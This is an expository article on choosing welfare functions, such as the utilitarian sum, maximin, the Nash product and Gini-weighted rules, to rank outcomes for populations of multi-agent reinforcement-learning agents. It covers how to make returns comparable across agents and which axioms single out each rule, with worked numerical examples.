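# Choosing a welfare function for populations of artificial agents

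## Learning agents, returns and the need for a rule that ranks outcomes

A welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a group. It takes a list of numbers recording how well each member fares and turns the list into a single number or a place in a ranking. Economists devised such rules to compare distributions of income and other goods among people. Researchers in artificial intelligence now apply the same rules to groups of software agents that learn side by side, where the numbers are the rewards the agents collect.

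A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the function from observations to actions, to increase the total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents do this in a shared environment. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) introduces the subject with an example of three robots collecting apples on a grid. Each robot and each apple has a level, and robots can collect an apple only if the levels of the robots next to it add up to at least the apple's level. At each step, each agent chooses one of six actions (four moves, collecting, or doing nothing), the grid changes in response to all three choices at once, and each agent receives its own reward. An episode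 ends when the apples are gone or time runs out.

The designer decides which agents get rewarded and for what. If every agent gets +1 whenever any robot collects an apple, the three agents share a single goal. In the version Albrecht and colleagues use for most of the book, only the robots that helped collect an apple get a reward. The agents then have a reason to race one another to the easy apples, but they still need one another for the heavy ones.

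The policies of all the agents together make up the joint policy, written π = (π₁, …, πₙ). An agent's return is the reward it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and averaged over everything that chance might do:

Uᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + …]

Each robot's return depends on what the other two do, so only the joint policy as a whole determines the returns. Each joint policy yields a list of returns (U₁, …, Uₙ), so choosing among joint policies means choosing among such lists. With a single agent, the list has one entry, and the best policy is the one that makes it largest. This is why single-agent reinforcement learning avoids the normative questions that dominate the multi-agent case, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* A group with one shared reward also avoids them, because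 all the entries are equal.

### How far Pareto comparison goes

The least controversial way to compare two lists of returns is Pareto dominance. One joint policy Pareto-dominates another if it gives every agent at least as high a return and at least one agent a higher return. A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy dominates it. Hardly anyone would object to replacing a dominated joint policy with one that dominates it, since the switch lowers no agent's return.

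Take three agents and three joint policies that training might produce, with invented returns:

A = (12, 9, 1), B = (7, 7, 4), C = (5, 5, 5).

Under A, the first two agents do very well and the third gets next to nothing. B narrows the gap and C closes it. Moving from A to B lowers the first two agents' combined return by 7 and raises the third agent's return by 3. Moving from B to C lowers the combined return of the first two by another 4 and raises the third's by 1. Pareto comparison would rule out a fourth joint policy with returns (5, 5, 4), which both B and C dominate, but it cannot rank A, B and C, because every switch between them makes at least one agent worse off.

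The more agents there are, the less likely it is that one joint policy Pareto-dominates another. In a crude model, a separate coin toss decides which of two joint policies is better for each agent, and one policy dominates only if all the tosses agree. With n agents, the probability of this is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 4 for three agents and 1 in 512 for ten. Domination is more common in real games where the agents' interests overlap, but it never occurs in fully competitive ones. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls the Pareto criterion "meaningless" in those settings because every joint policy is Pareto-optimal.

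Game theory offers stability as an alternative criterion. A Nash equilibrium, the standard target in MARL research, is a joint policy in which no agent could raise its return by changing only its own policy. But stability is a poor guide to how well the agents do. Garrido-Merchán shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher return whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total return of 2 rather than the 6 from mutual cooperation. Garrido-Merchán remarks that a designer who asks for equilibrium has picked the outcome worth 2 "without saying so".

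Other games have several equilibria. Garrido-Merchán's version of the game in which two agents want to meet but prefer different places has three, with returns of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3). Knowing that training reached an equilibrium doesn't tell us which one it reached, and anyone who wants the best one needs a further rule for ranking them. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) uses a weighted sum of returns as its rule, where the weights set how much each agent counts.

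### The welfare function nobody named

Training on a collective objective requires a rule that ranks outcomes. A learning algorithm improves a joint policy through many small changes, and it needs a way to determine whether each one is an improvement. Most changes that matter will help some agents and hurt others, and Pareto comparison cannot rank those. Any single number that the designer computes from the agents' returns and sets the algorithm to increase is a welfare function, whether or not the designer thinks of it that way.

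The rule for ranking outcomes is usually the sum of the agents' expected returns. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) defines its global objective as maximizing this sum, in one line of the preliminaries. The choice does no harm there, because the paper deals with games in which all the agents have the same optimal joint policies, and whatever is best for each agent is also best under any sensible rule for the group. In a game with conflicting interests, maximizing the sum would determine how returns are distributed among the agents.

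Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that across machine learning, even an unweighted average implies a judgment about how value should be distributed. Their example is accuracy, a standard objective in the field. Maximizing accuracy over a population amounts to assuming that each person gains one unit from a correct prediction about them and nothing from a wrong one, and that everyone's unit counts the same. That assumption may be fine for sorting photographs, but it becomes a contestable policy choice when the predictions decide which students get extra help before an exam.

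*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented case in which a logistics company uses a learning agent to maximize completed deliveries. Deliveries increase, but complaints come in from places where service has become much worse. The engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, and service then gets worse elsewhere. The agent had been maximizing a welfare function from the first day, although nobody at the company had deliberately chosen one.

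A designer could set no collective objective and let each agent pursue its own return. The designer would still have to judge whether the outcome of the agents' learning was good.

### Six rules and what they choose

Six rules come up often. In the table, U₁, …, Uₙ are the returns, and L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ … ≤ Lₙ are the same returns sorted from lowest to highest.

| Rule | Formula | A = (12, 9, 1) | B = (7, 7, 4) | C = (5, 5, 5) | First choice |
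|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | U₁ + … + Uₙ | 22 | 18 | 15 | A |
| Maximin | L₁ | 1 | 4 | 5 | C |
| Leximin | compare L₁; if tied, L₂; if still tied, L₃; and so on | third | second | first | C |
| Prioritarian | g(U₁) + … + g(Uₙ), with g increasing and strictly concave (here the square root) | 7.46 | 7.29 | 6.71 | A |
| Nash | (U₁ − d₁) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ), with d a fallback point (here zero) and all gains positive | 108 | 196 | 125 | B |
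| Gini-weighted | w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ, with the largest weight on the lowest return (here 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | B |

Each of the three joint policies is best under some commonly used rule. The sum ranks A first because each step toward equality lowers the total, first by 4 and then by 3. Maximin and leximin rank C first because each step raises the lowest return, however much the other two agents lose. These two rules differ only when the lowest returns are tied. Maximin ranks (5, 5, 5) and (9, 6, 5) equally, while leximin ranks the second higher. With the numbers used here, the Nash and Gini-weighted rules rank B first, because giving up 7 to gain 3 raises the score under both rules, while giving up 4 to gain 1 lowers it.

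Prioritarian welfare is a family of functions, and its entry in the table depends heavily on the choice of g. A concave g flattens as it rises, so an extra unit of return adds less welfare when it goes to an agent that already has a high return. The square root flattens gently, and joint policy A still ranks first. With the logarithm, B ranks first, and the ranking is the same as Nash's with a fallback of zero, because a sum of logarithms orders lists exactly as a product does. With g(U) = −1/U⁵, which is much more sharply curved, C ranks first.

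Different Gini weights can also produce different rankings. Equal weights give the utilitarian ranking, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives maximin, which *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses.

Economists call both the sum and the product of agents' returns welfare functions, but Albrecht and colleagues reserve the word "welfare" for the sum and call the product "fairness". They compare three joint policies that give two agents returns of (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3). The sum is 6 each time, while the product rises from 5 to 8 to 9. The six rules are not a complete list. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) gives several welfare functions for two learning agents that bargain over a joint policy, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, under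 which each agent gains the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

A welfare function can also rank more than one outcome as best. In the textbook's version of the meeting game, one meeting place gives the agents returns of (10, 7) and the other gives (7, 10). If the agents have the same fallback point, every rule in the table ranks the two places equally, because none of the rules depends on which agent gets which return. The agents must then choose a place by some other means.

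### From economics to reinforcement learning

The rules come from welfare economics and from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individuals' preferences or interests into one collective judgment. Abram Bergson introduced the term "social welfare function" in 1938 because he wanted economists to state the value judgments behind their recommendations. John Nash derived the product rule in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two parties, and John Harsanyi published a well-known defense of the sum in 1955. The political philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous. John Weymark gave the Gini-weighted rule its general form in 1981, in work on measuring income inequality.

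Reinforcement learning used the sum of agents' rewards from the start, in the form of a team reward, and adopted the other rules later. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* lists earlier uses of Gini-weighted welfare, the first from 2019. In 2022, *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* compared the sum, the minimum, the Gini-weighted rule and the Nash product as training objectives. Earlier work on fairness had mostly used the minimum and the Gini-weighted rule, and the paper proposed the Nash product as an alternative because of the axioms it satisfies.

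Much of this literature concerns one agent that serves several users. Fan and colleagues, for example, treat each entry in the list as the utility of a user to whom the agent should be fair. The same formulas apply to several agents that each have a reward, although whether the numbers belong to people or to programs matters a good deal morally. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) describes minimum, Gini-weighted and Nash welfare as popular fairness measures in the multi-agent field.

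### Objective, yardstick, moral claim

Welfare functions can be used in different ways. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi use one as a training objective. They study games in which one agent, the leader, moves first and benefits from it. In a repeated meeting game, a permanent leader would collect 2 per round and its partner 1. They add a mediator, an extra learning agent that decides who leads, and train it to maximize the lowest of the players' expected returns. The players still pursue their own rewards, so the welfare function affects their behavior only through the mediator.

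A welfare function used only to evaluate outcomes does not affect training. The designer trains the agents by any method, then computes the sum or the minimum of their returns. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that research on fairness in machine learning mostly treats welfare this way, as an alternative means of evaluating outcomes. Game theorists similarly compare what self-interested agents achieve with what a central planner could have achieved, which presupposes that welfare is the sum of the agents' returns. In the prisoner's dilemma, these sums are 2 and 6.

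Claiming that outcome B is morally better than A goes further than setting an engineering target. It is a value judgment, and Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that questions of equity always require one. The claim also depends on two conditions that an engineering target does not need to meet. First, the returns must measure something that matters to someone, which is doubtful if the agents are warehouse robots but plausible if each acts for a person. Second, a return of 5 must mean roughly the same thing for one agent as for another.

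The same designer can reasonably use different rules in the three roles. The sum is convenient for training because adding the agents' rewards at every step produces one ordinary reward that standard algorithms can maximize. The minimum and the product of the returns don't break down into steps like that. A designer might therefore train on the sum, arrive at A, and then reject it because the lowest return is 1. But support for a rule in one role shouldn't count as support for it in another. A rule that makes training run smoothly may still distribute returns badly, and a good moral argument for maximin is no evidence that agents trained on the lowest return will learn anything useful.

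## Making the returns of different agents comparable

Adding returns of 12, 9 and 1 to get 22 assumes that a unit of return is worth the same whichever agent collects it. Calling the third agent the worst off assumes that its 1 and the first agent's 12 are on the same scale. Reinforcement learning guarantees neither assumption, because a reward function is adequate for a single agent if it ranks that agent's policies correctly, and many different reward functions produce the same ranking.

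If a designer multiplies all of one agent's rewards by a positive constant b, every return available to the agent changes by the same factor, so its best policy stays the same. The best policy also stays the same if the designer adds a constant c to the agent's reward at every step of a task that always lasts T steps, because every return rises by c·T (with discounting, by c·(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)). The length must be fixed because an agent that can end the episode early has a reason to stall if each step earns a bonus and a reason to hurry if each step carries a penalty. In a fixed-length task, the designer can therefore replace an agent's return U with a + bU, for any a and any positive b, without changing what is best for that agent given the others' behavior.

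The same problem arises in utility theory. If a person's choices among gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function can represent them, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of Alice, who compares coffee with tea, and Bob, who compares beer with vodka. Given only their utility functions, it is meaningless to say that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice as great as the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

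*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) points out that a game keeps the same Nash equilibria when each player's payoffs get a new zero and a new unit of their own. A designer can therefore ignore the scales when looking only for a stable joint policy, but not when ranking joint policies.

### Two policies on three scales

Suppose two agents can follow either of two joint policies, X with returns of (10, 0.2) or Y with returns of (6, 0.9). Moving from X to Y lowers agent 1's return by 4 and raises agent 2's by 0.7. The table shows which policy each of three rules chooses, and the scores it assigns, when agent 2's reward scale changes. The fallback point for the Nash product is zero throughout.

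| Agent 2's returns | X | Y | Sum | Maximin | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (10, 0.2) | (6, 0.9) | X (10.2 to 6.9) | Y (0.9 to 0.2) | Y (5.4 to 2) |
| Multiplied by 100 | (10, 20) | (6, 90) | Y (96 to 30) | X (10 to 6) | Y (540 to 200) |
| Original plus 5 | (10, 5.2) | (6, 5.9) | X (15.2 to 11.9) | Y (5.9 to 5.2) | X (52 to 35.4) |

The factor of 100 could come from counting in cents instead of dollars, and the extra 5 from a bonus of 0.05 per step over 100 steps. Neither gives agent 2 a reason to act differently.

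Multiplying agent 2's returns by 100 increases its gain under Y to 70, which outweighs agent 1's loss of 4, so the sum switches to Y. Any multiplier above about 5.7 is enough. Maximin switches from Y to X, because agent 1 now has the lowest return under both policies and does better under X. This switch requires a multiplier above 30. The Nash product doesn't switch at any multiplier, because both policies' products are multiplied by the same factor.

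Adding 5 to agent 2's returns raises both sums equally, so the sum still picks X. The Nash product depends on ratios, which the addition changes. Agent 2's original return is 4.5 times as high under Y as under X, but after the addition it is only 1.13 times as high, which no longer makes up for agent 1's fall from 10 to 6. Adding any constant above 0.85 switches the Nash choice from Y to X. Maximin still picks Y after 5 is added, but its choice also depends on the constant. Adding 6 instead gives returns of (10, 6.2) under X and (6, 6.9) under Y, and maximin picks X.

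### What each rule has to compare

Amartya Sen gave economists a way to study this in 1970. He treated a welfare rule as a function of the whole table of individual scores and asked which changes to the table should leave the collective ranking the same. Calling a change irrelevant means that whatever it alters in the scores carries no information. Kevin Roberts systematically worked out the possible kinds of change in 1980. Applying this method to the six rules gives the following requirements.

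| Rule | What the returns must make comparable | Changes that never alter the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Gains and losses across agents | A common positive factor; a separate constant for each agent |
| Maximin, leximin | Levels across agents | Any strictly increasing function, the same for every agent |
| Nash | Each agent's gains over its own fallback, as ratios | A separate positive factor for each agent, if the fallback changes with it |
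| Gini-weighted | Both levels and gains across agents | A common positive factor and a common constant |
| Prioritarian | Depends on g | With the square root, a common positive factor only |

Gini-weighted welfare requires return levels that are comparable across agents, to sort them, and comparable gains, to trade them off against one another. The prioritarian rule with a square root also requires a meaningful zero. In the three-agent example of the previous section, that rule ranked A = (12, 9, 1) above B = (7, 7, 4). Subtracting 1 from every return, as a fixed running cost might, reverses the ranking, with scores of 6.15 for A and 6.63 for B.

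Nash welfare requires a zero that stands for something definite, such as what each agent gets if cooperation breaks down. Sharing an arbitrary zero isn't enough. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) prove that a common but arbitrary zero, with a separate unit for each individual, gives a planner no more usable information than scores that aren't comparable at all.

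Their paper also shows that the choice of rule depends on what the planner may compare across individuals. If the planner may compare nothing, a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and under Arrow's other conditions the only possible rule is dictatorship, in which one individual's ranking always prevails. If the planner may compare gains but not levels, adding an anonymity condition leads to the sum. If the planner may compare levels but not gains, a closely related list of conditions leads to leximin. Nebel (2024) describes the same strategy of combining assumptions about comparability with other conditions, which the next section covers, to single out views such as utilitarianism and Rawls's difference principle. For a designer, this means that the dispute between the sum and leximin is partly about what the reward numbers mean.

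### Dividing by the attainable range

If the raw numbers aren't comparable, a designer can try to make them so. The best-known method rescales each agent's return so that its worst attainable value becomes 0 and its best becomes 1:

Kᵢ(π) = (Uᵢ(π) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here minᵢ and maxᵢ are agent i's lowest and highest returns across all available joint policies. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) named and defended the rule of adding these rescaled returns. The sum doesn't depend on the original units, so multiplying agent 2's rewards by 100 or adding 5 to them no longer affects the result.

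The method makes the substantial assumption that moving an agent from its worst outcome to its best counts equally for every agent. An agent whose return can only vary between 5.0 and 5.1 gets as much weight for that 0.1 difference as another agent gets for the difference between starvation and plenty.

Rescaling also makes the comparison between two policies depend on which other policies are available. With only X and Y available, each agent has a rescaled return of 1 under its better policy and 0 under the other, so the policies tie. If the agents can also stand idle, with returns of (0, 0), agent 1's range is 10 and agent 2's is 0.9. X then scores 1 + 0.22 = 1.22 and Y scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so Y ranks higher. Suppose there is also a fourth joint policy in which the two robots crash, with returns of (−1, −10). Both agents do worst under it and nobody would choose it, but it increases agent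 2's range to 10.9. Agent 2's gain from Y over X shrinks to 0.06 on the new scale, and X now ranks higher, by 1.94 to 1.64.

Arrow objected decades ago that adding an option that everyone ranks last can change the ranking of the top options. Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence and weaken Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. They describe their version as mainly dropping the requirement that collective preferences ignore changes in the intensity of individual preferences. The defense is that intensity shows up only in comparison with further options, so we can't say that an agent gains a lot from Y without something to measure the gain against.

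d'Aspremont and Gevers think Arrow's objection loses much of its force if the set of options is fixed and already contains the worst imaginable outcome for each individual. A simulated environment comes close to that, because its rules fix every joint policy that could occur. But the extremes may still be bizarre. An agent's lowest return might require its teammates to ram it for the whole episode, and its highest might require them to serve it like staff. Putting a pit on the map would then change how much each agent counts, even if no trained agent ever went near the pit.

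A designer can choose less extreme reference points. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the general approach as setting a "good" option at 1 and a "bad" one at 0, usually but not necessarily the best and the worst. For example, 0 could be the return from random behavior and 1 the return of a competent hand-written program. The crash then doesn't affect the scale, but the designer has to make a value judgment when choosing the reference points.

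### Equalizing the variance

It isn't clear why we should equalize the distance from worst to best rather than some other quantity. Sen objected that setting the worst option to 0 and the sum over all the options to 1 is just as symmetrical. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalize the distance from the mean to the maximum. Basic axioms such as symmetry and continuity don't settle the choice, because *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists several methods that satisfy them all, including max–min and max–mean scaling.

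Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose equalizing the variance, the average squared distance of an agent's returns from their mean, by dividing each agent's returns by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They focus on how to weigh rival moral theories, but they intend the method for people's utilities too. They argue that it best captures the idea of giving everyone an "equal say". They make that idea precise in two ways and look for scaling methods that follow from reasonable assumptions under each. Variance scaling follows from both versions and range scaling from only one, so they tentatively prefer variance scaling.

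Variance scaling has one clear advantage for learning agents. A freak outcome can set the range however unlikely it is, but its effect on the variance depends on its probability. Suppose X, Y and idling are equally likely and the crash has a probability of one in a thousand. Moving from X to Y then loses agent 1 about 0.97 standard deviations and gains agent 2 about 1.38, so variance scaling picks Y, whereas range scaling picks X because of the crash. If all four policies are equally likely, variance scaling picks X too.

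The method needs a probability distribution over joint policies, and it isn't obvious where to get one. Drawing network parameters at random produces mostly useless behavior. Using the policies seen in training makes how much each agent counts depend on the learning algorithm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would average over every set of options that the decision-maker might face, weighted by prior probabilities. This average is well defined but hard to compute for a robot team.

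They reject the convenient alternative of rescaling within each choice separately, because it can go in circles. Three agents are enough to show this. Let three joint policies have these returns:

P = (3, 1, 2), Q = (2, 3, 1), R = (1, 2, 3).

When a choice contains only two options, range and variance scaling both reduce each agent's preference to a vote of fixed size. Three agents voting on pairs of joint policies could then favor P over Q, Q over R, and R over P, each by two votes to one. A training procedure that compared each candidate update with the current joint policy, and rescaled returns within that pair, could cycle among the three policies forever while recording an improvement each time.

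### Subtracting a fallback return

The remaining method sets only the zero point of each agent's scale. Each agent's score becomes Uᵢ − dᵢ, where dᵢ is the return it would get without cooperation. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* calls dᵢ the disagreement value. In its repeated version of the meeting game, dᵢ is the return each agent gets when the two go to different places, which is zero for both.

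Subtracting each agent's fallback return fixes the Nash product in the third row of the X/Y table. If agent 2's returns rise by 5 in every outcome, its fallback also rises from 0 to 5, and the products return to 2 and 5.4. The subtraction doesn't change which outcome the sum favors, because constants don't affect that choice. For maximin, it removes the effect of constants but not the problem of units. Agent 1's gain of 6 and agent 2's gain of 90 still need a common unit before anyone can say which is smaller. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* lists the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules as unaffected by each agent's choice of zero and unit, and the sum and the minimum gain as affected. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is unaffected because it compares fractions of each agent's largest possible gain, but as with range scaling, its choice can then depend on options that nobody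 selects.

Subtracting a fallback assumes that the fallback is a morally suitable starting point. For a team of learning agents, the fallback could be the returns from standing still, from acting at random, or from the equilibrium they reach when each trains selfishly, and these can differ a lot. If agent 2's fallback is 0, Nash welfare is higher under Y. If it is −5, perhaps because the selfish equilibrium involves collisions, the gains are (10, 5.2) under X and (6, 5.9) under Y, and Nash welfare is higher under X. The Nash rule also tends to favor an agent that has little to lose if cooperation breaks down, which matters most when rival designers bargain over a joint policy.

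Unrelated policies don't affect this scale unless they change the fallback. The scale is less reliable when an agent's return is close to its fallback. If agent 2's fallback is 0.3, X leaves agent 2 worse off than no cooperation, and the Nash product isn't defined for X. A small error in estimating the fallback can therefore rule out a joint policy.

### Scales that move during training

All three methods assume that the relevant returns are known, which is usually false in multi-agent learning. Finding agent i's best attainable return means solving a separate learning problem in which all agents act to maximize agent i's return. With n agents, that is n extra problems, each possibly as hard as the original. The designer can instead use a theoretical upper bound, such as the highest possible reward per step times the number of steps, but the agent may be unable to get near it.

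If the best return seen so far is used as a shortcut for setting each agent's range, the ranking of X and Y can change during training even though their returns do not. Suppose that idling gives a return of zero and agent 2's best return to date is 0.9. Range scaling then prefers Y, as above. Later in training, the agents discover a joint policy that gives agent 2 a return of 9 and agent 1 a return of zero. Agent 2's range is now ten times as wide, so each unit of its return counts for a tenth as much. X now scores 1.02 and Y scores 0.7, so range scaling prefers X.

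An agent that has explored little has a narrow range of observed returns, so dividing by that range gives each unit of its return a large weight. If an agent has never found a reward, its range and variance are both zero, and the designer can't divide by them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a moral theory that ranks all options equally, and they leave such a theory unscaled because scaling it would make no difference. The scale does matter for a learning agent, which may seem indifferent only because it hasn't yet discovered what is rewarding. When it first gets a reward of 0.01, dividing by a tiny observed range can make that event dominate the collective objective.

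Fallback returns drift too if the designer estimates them from agents that are still learning. The designer can prevent this by estimating all the scales in a preliminary phase and then freezing them. Scores from different stages of training then remain comparable, even if the scales are wrong.

Engineers also rescale rewards to help neural networks learn, which has nothing to do with fairness. Networks learn poorly from targets that range from 0.01 to 10,000. Early agents for Atari games clipped every reward to lie between −1 and 1, which erased the difference between small and large rewards. In 2016, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced a gentler method called PopArt. It rescales the targets of the network that predicts returns, using a running mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same when the scaling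 changes. For a single agent with a single task, this doesn't change the goal.

With several agents, the effect of rescaling depends on whether the software converts each agent's predictions back to the original units before adding them. If it does, the welfare function is unchanged. If it adds the rescaled numbers, each agent's weight becomes one divided by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 for agent 1 and 0.4 for agent 2. Code that appears to maximize U₁ + U₂ then pushes toward a higher U₁/4 + U₂/0.4 instead. On that scale, moving from X to Y lowers agent 1's return by 1 and raises agent 2's by 1.75, so training favors Y even though X has the higher U₁ + U₂. The designer has unintentionally adopted variance scaling, with weights that change with every batch of data.

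### Can designers just fix the scale?

A skeptic will say that none of these methods is neutral, because each equalizes something and the choice of what to equalize settles whose gains count. Leaving the raw numbers alone is also a choice. d'Aspremont and Gevers largely agree. They call the selection of comparable scales "a momentous and thorny task" and say that the theory they survey doesn't help with it. Thoroughly rational observers can disagree about the scales even before they apply a welfare function.

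Nash welfare doesn't require the agents' returns to share a common unit. Fan and colleagues present this as a practical benefit, since designers needn't tune the relative scales of the rewards. In their delivery example, multiplying the rewards for neglected places by a constant would have made no difference under Nash welfare. But ignoring units is itself a judgment, because it means that doubling one agent's gain exactly offsets halving another's, whatever the amounts. If the returns in the X/Y example are dollars, agent 1 loses four dollars so that agent 2 can gain seventy cents. A designer who knows that the dollars are comparable may see this as discarding useful information.

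The puzzle about Alice and Bob arises because an observer has to infer their utilities from their choices. A better answer to the skeptic is that nobody has to infer an artificial agent's rewards, because a designer wrote them. If the designer gives each robot a reward of 1 per apple and declares that an apple counts the same whoever collects it, the scale is fixed. The framework of d'Aspremont and Gevers allows this, since the scores needn't be anyone's utilities and an observer may assign them according to what is desirable for society. They also mention an argument that when a single good is at stake, well-being should be measured by consumption itself, because only that measure has hard evidence behind it.

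Stipulation works well when one designer writes all the rewards in the same physical unit. It works less well for rewards as engineers usually write them, with bonuses for exploring, penalties for each step and multipliers adjusted until the agents learned. Those terms help with training but don't measure how well an agent does. It is sensible to use the shaped rewards for learning and a plain count of apples or dollars for comparing joint policies. Stipulation also fails when the agents belong to different owners, any of whom could inflate their own agent's rewards, or when the rewards come from a model trained on human ratings, whose zero and unit are arbitrary.

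Even then, a designer needn't know the exact exchange rate between two agents' returns. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) develops a middle position between precise comparisons and none, and finds that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the options considerably. In the X/Y example, the sum is higher under X if a unit of agent 2's return is worth less than about 5.7 units of agent 1's, and higher under Y if it is worth more. A designer who knows only that the rate is between 1 and 5 can therefore choose X. If the plausible rates run from 1 to 20, the designer needs to find out more about what agent 2's rewards represent before using the sum to choose between the two policies.

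## The axioms, and which rules they single out

Even when the returns share a scale, the designer has to choose a rule. Economists state general conditions, called axioms, that an acceptable rule should meet, and then prove which rules meet them. This is more useful than judging rules by single examples, because people disagree about the examples. If only one rule meets a short list of axioms, anyone who dislikes that rule has to say which axiom is wrong.

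Below, U and V are the lists of returns under two joint policies. U ≽ V means that U ranks at least as high as V, U ≻ V means that U ranks higher, and U ∼ V means that the two tie.

### What each axiom requires

The weak Pareto principle requires U ≻ V if Uᵢ > Vᵢ for every agent i. The strong Pareto principle requires U ≻ V if Uᵢ ≥ Vᵢ for every agent and Uᵢ > Vᵢ for at least one. Both rank (6, 6, 6) above (5, 5, 5). Only the strong form ranks (9, 6, 5) above (5, 5, 5), because the third agent gains nothing and the weak form requires every agent to gain. Maximin ranks those two lists equally, so it satisfies only the weak form.

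Anonymity requires U ∼ V whenever the two lists contain the same numbers in a different order, so (12, 9, 1) ties with (1, 12, 9).

The transfer principle favors a more equal split of the same combined return between two agents. If the returns U and V of two joint policies differ only for agents i and j, with Uᵢ + Uⱼ = Vᵢ + Vⱼ and Vⱼ > Uⱼ ≥ Uᵢ > Vᵢ, the principle requires U ≽ V, or U ≻ V in its strict form. For example, moving one unit from the first agent to the second turns (12, 9, 1) into (11, 10, 1). The utilitarian rule is indifferent because the sum stays at 22, so it satisfies the principle only weakly. Maximin is also indifferent because the lowest return is still 1. The Nash product rises from 108 to 110, so the Nash rule ranks (11, 10, 1) higher.

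The principle doesn't apply when the total changes. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari et al., 2018) compares models that predict five people's salaries. One model gives everyone a benefit of 0.8, and another gives benefits of 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Heidari et al. prefer the second because four people gain and the fifth loses only 0.02. Minimizing inequality would favor the first model, as would maximin.

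Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, is much more demanding than the transfer principle. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) defines it by nearly the same conditions, but doesn't require the total to stay fixed. If Vⱼ > Uⱼ > Uᵢ > Vᵢ and no other agent's return changes, then U ≽ V, however much agent j loses. Hammond equity therefore ranks (2, 3) at least as high as (1, 100).

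Continuity means that a very small change in returns can't reverse a strict ranking. Formally, for every list V, the set of lists that rank at least as high as V and the set of lists that rank no higher than V must both contain their limits. Leximin violates this because it ranks (5 + ε, 6) above (5, 100) for every positive ε, but ranks (5, 6) below (5, 100).

Separability means that an agent with the same return under two joint policies does not affect how the policies rank. For three agents, (U₁, U₂, c) ≽ (V₁, V₂, c) must hold either for every value of c or for none. Gini-weighted welfare violates this. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, suppose two agents get (2, 12) under one joint policy and (4, 7) under another, while a third agent gets the same under both. If the third agent gets 0, the scores are 1.8 and 1.9, so the second policy ranks higher. If it gets 20, the scores are 6.8 and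 6.5, so the first ranks higher.

Scale invariance also comes in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker, common form requires the ranking to stay the same when every agent's returns are multiplied by the same positive factor. The stronger, separate form requires this even when the factors differ between agents. The sum satisfies only the common form, since multiplying only agent 2's returns by 100 reversed its ranking in the previous section.

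All six rules satisfy weak Pareto and anonymity. They differ on the other axioms:

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Transfer principle | Continuity | Separability | Common scale | Separate scales | Hammond equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximin | No | Weakly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Strictly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
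| Prioritarian | Yes | Strictly | Yes | Yes | If g is a power or logarithm | If g is a logarithm | No |
| Nash | Yes | Strictly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gini-weighted | If all weights are positive | Strictly if the weights fall at every rank | Yes | No, unless the weights are equal | Yes | No | No, unless all the weight is on the lowest |

The Nash entries assume that every agent has a fallback of zero and a positive return. If agents have different fallbacks, anonymity applies to their gains over those fallbacks instead of their returns.

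### From separability to a family of sums

The sum, the Nash product and every prioritarian rule rank lists by a total of the form g(U₁) + … + g(Uₙ). With three or more agents, every continuous rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and separability has this form.

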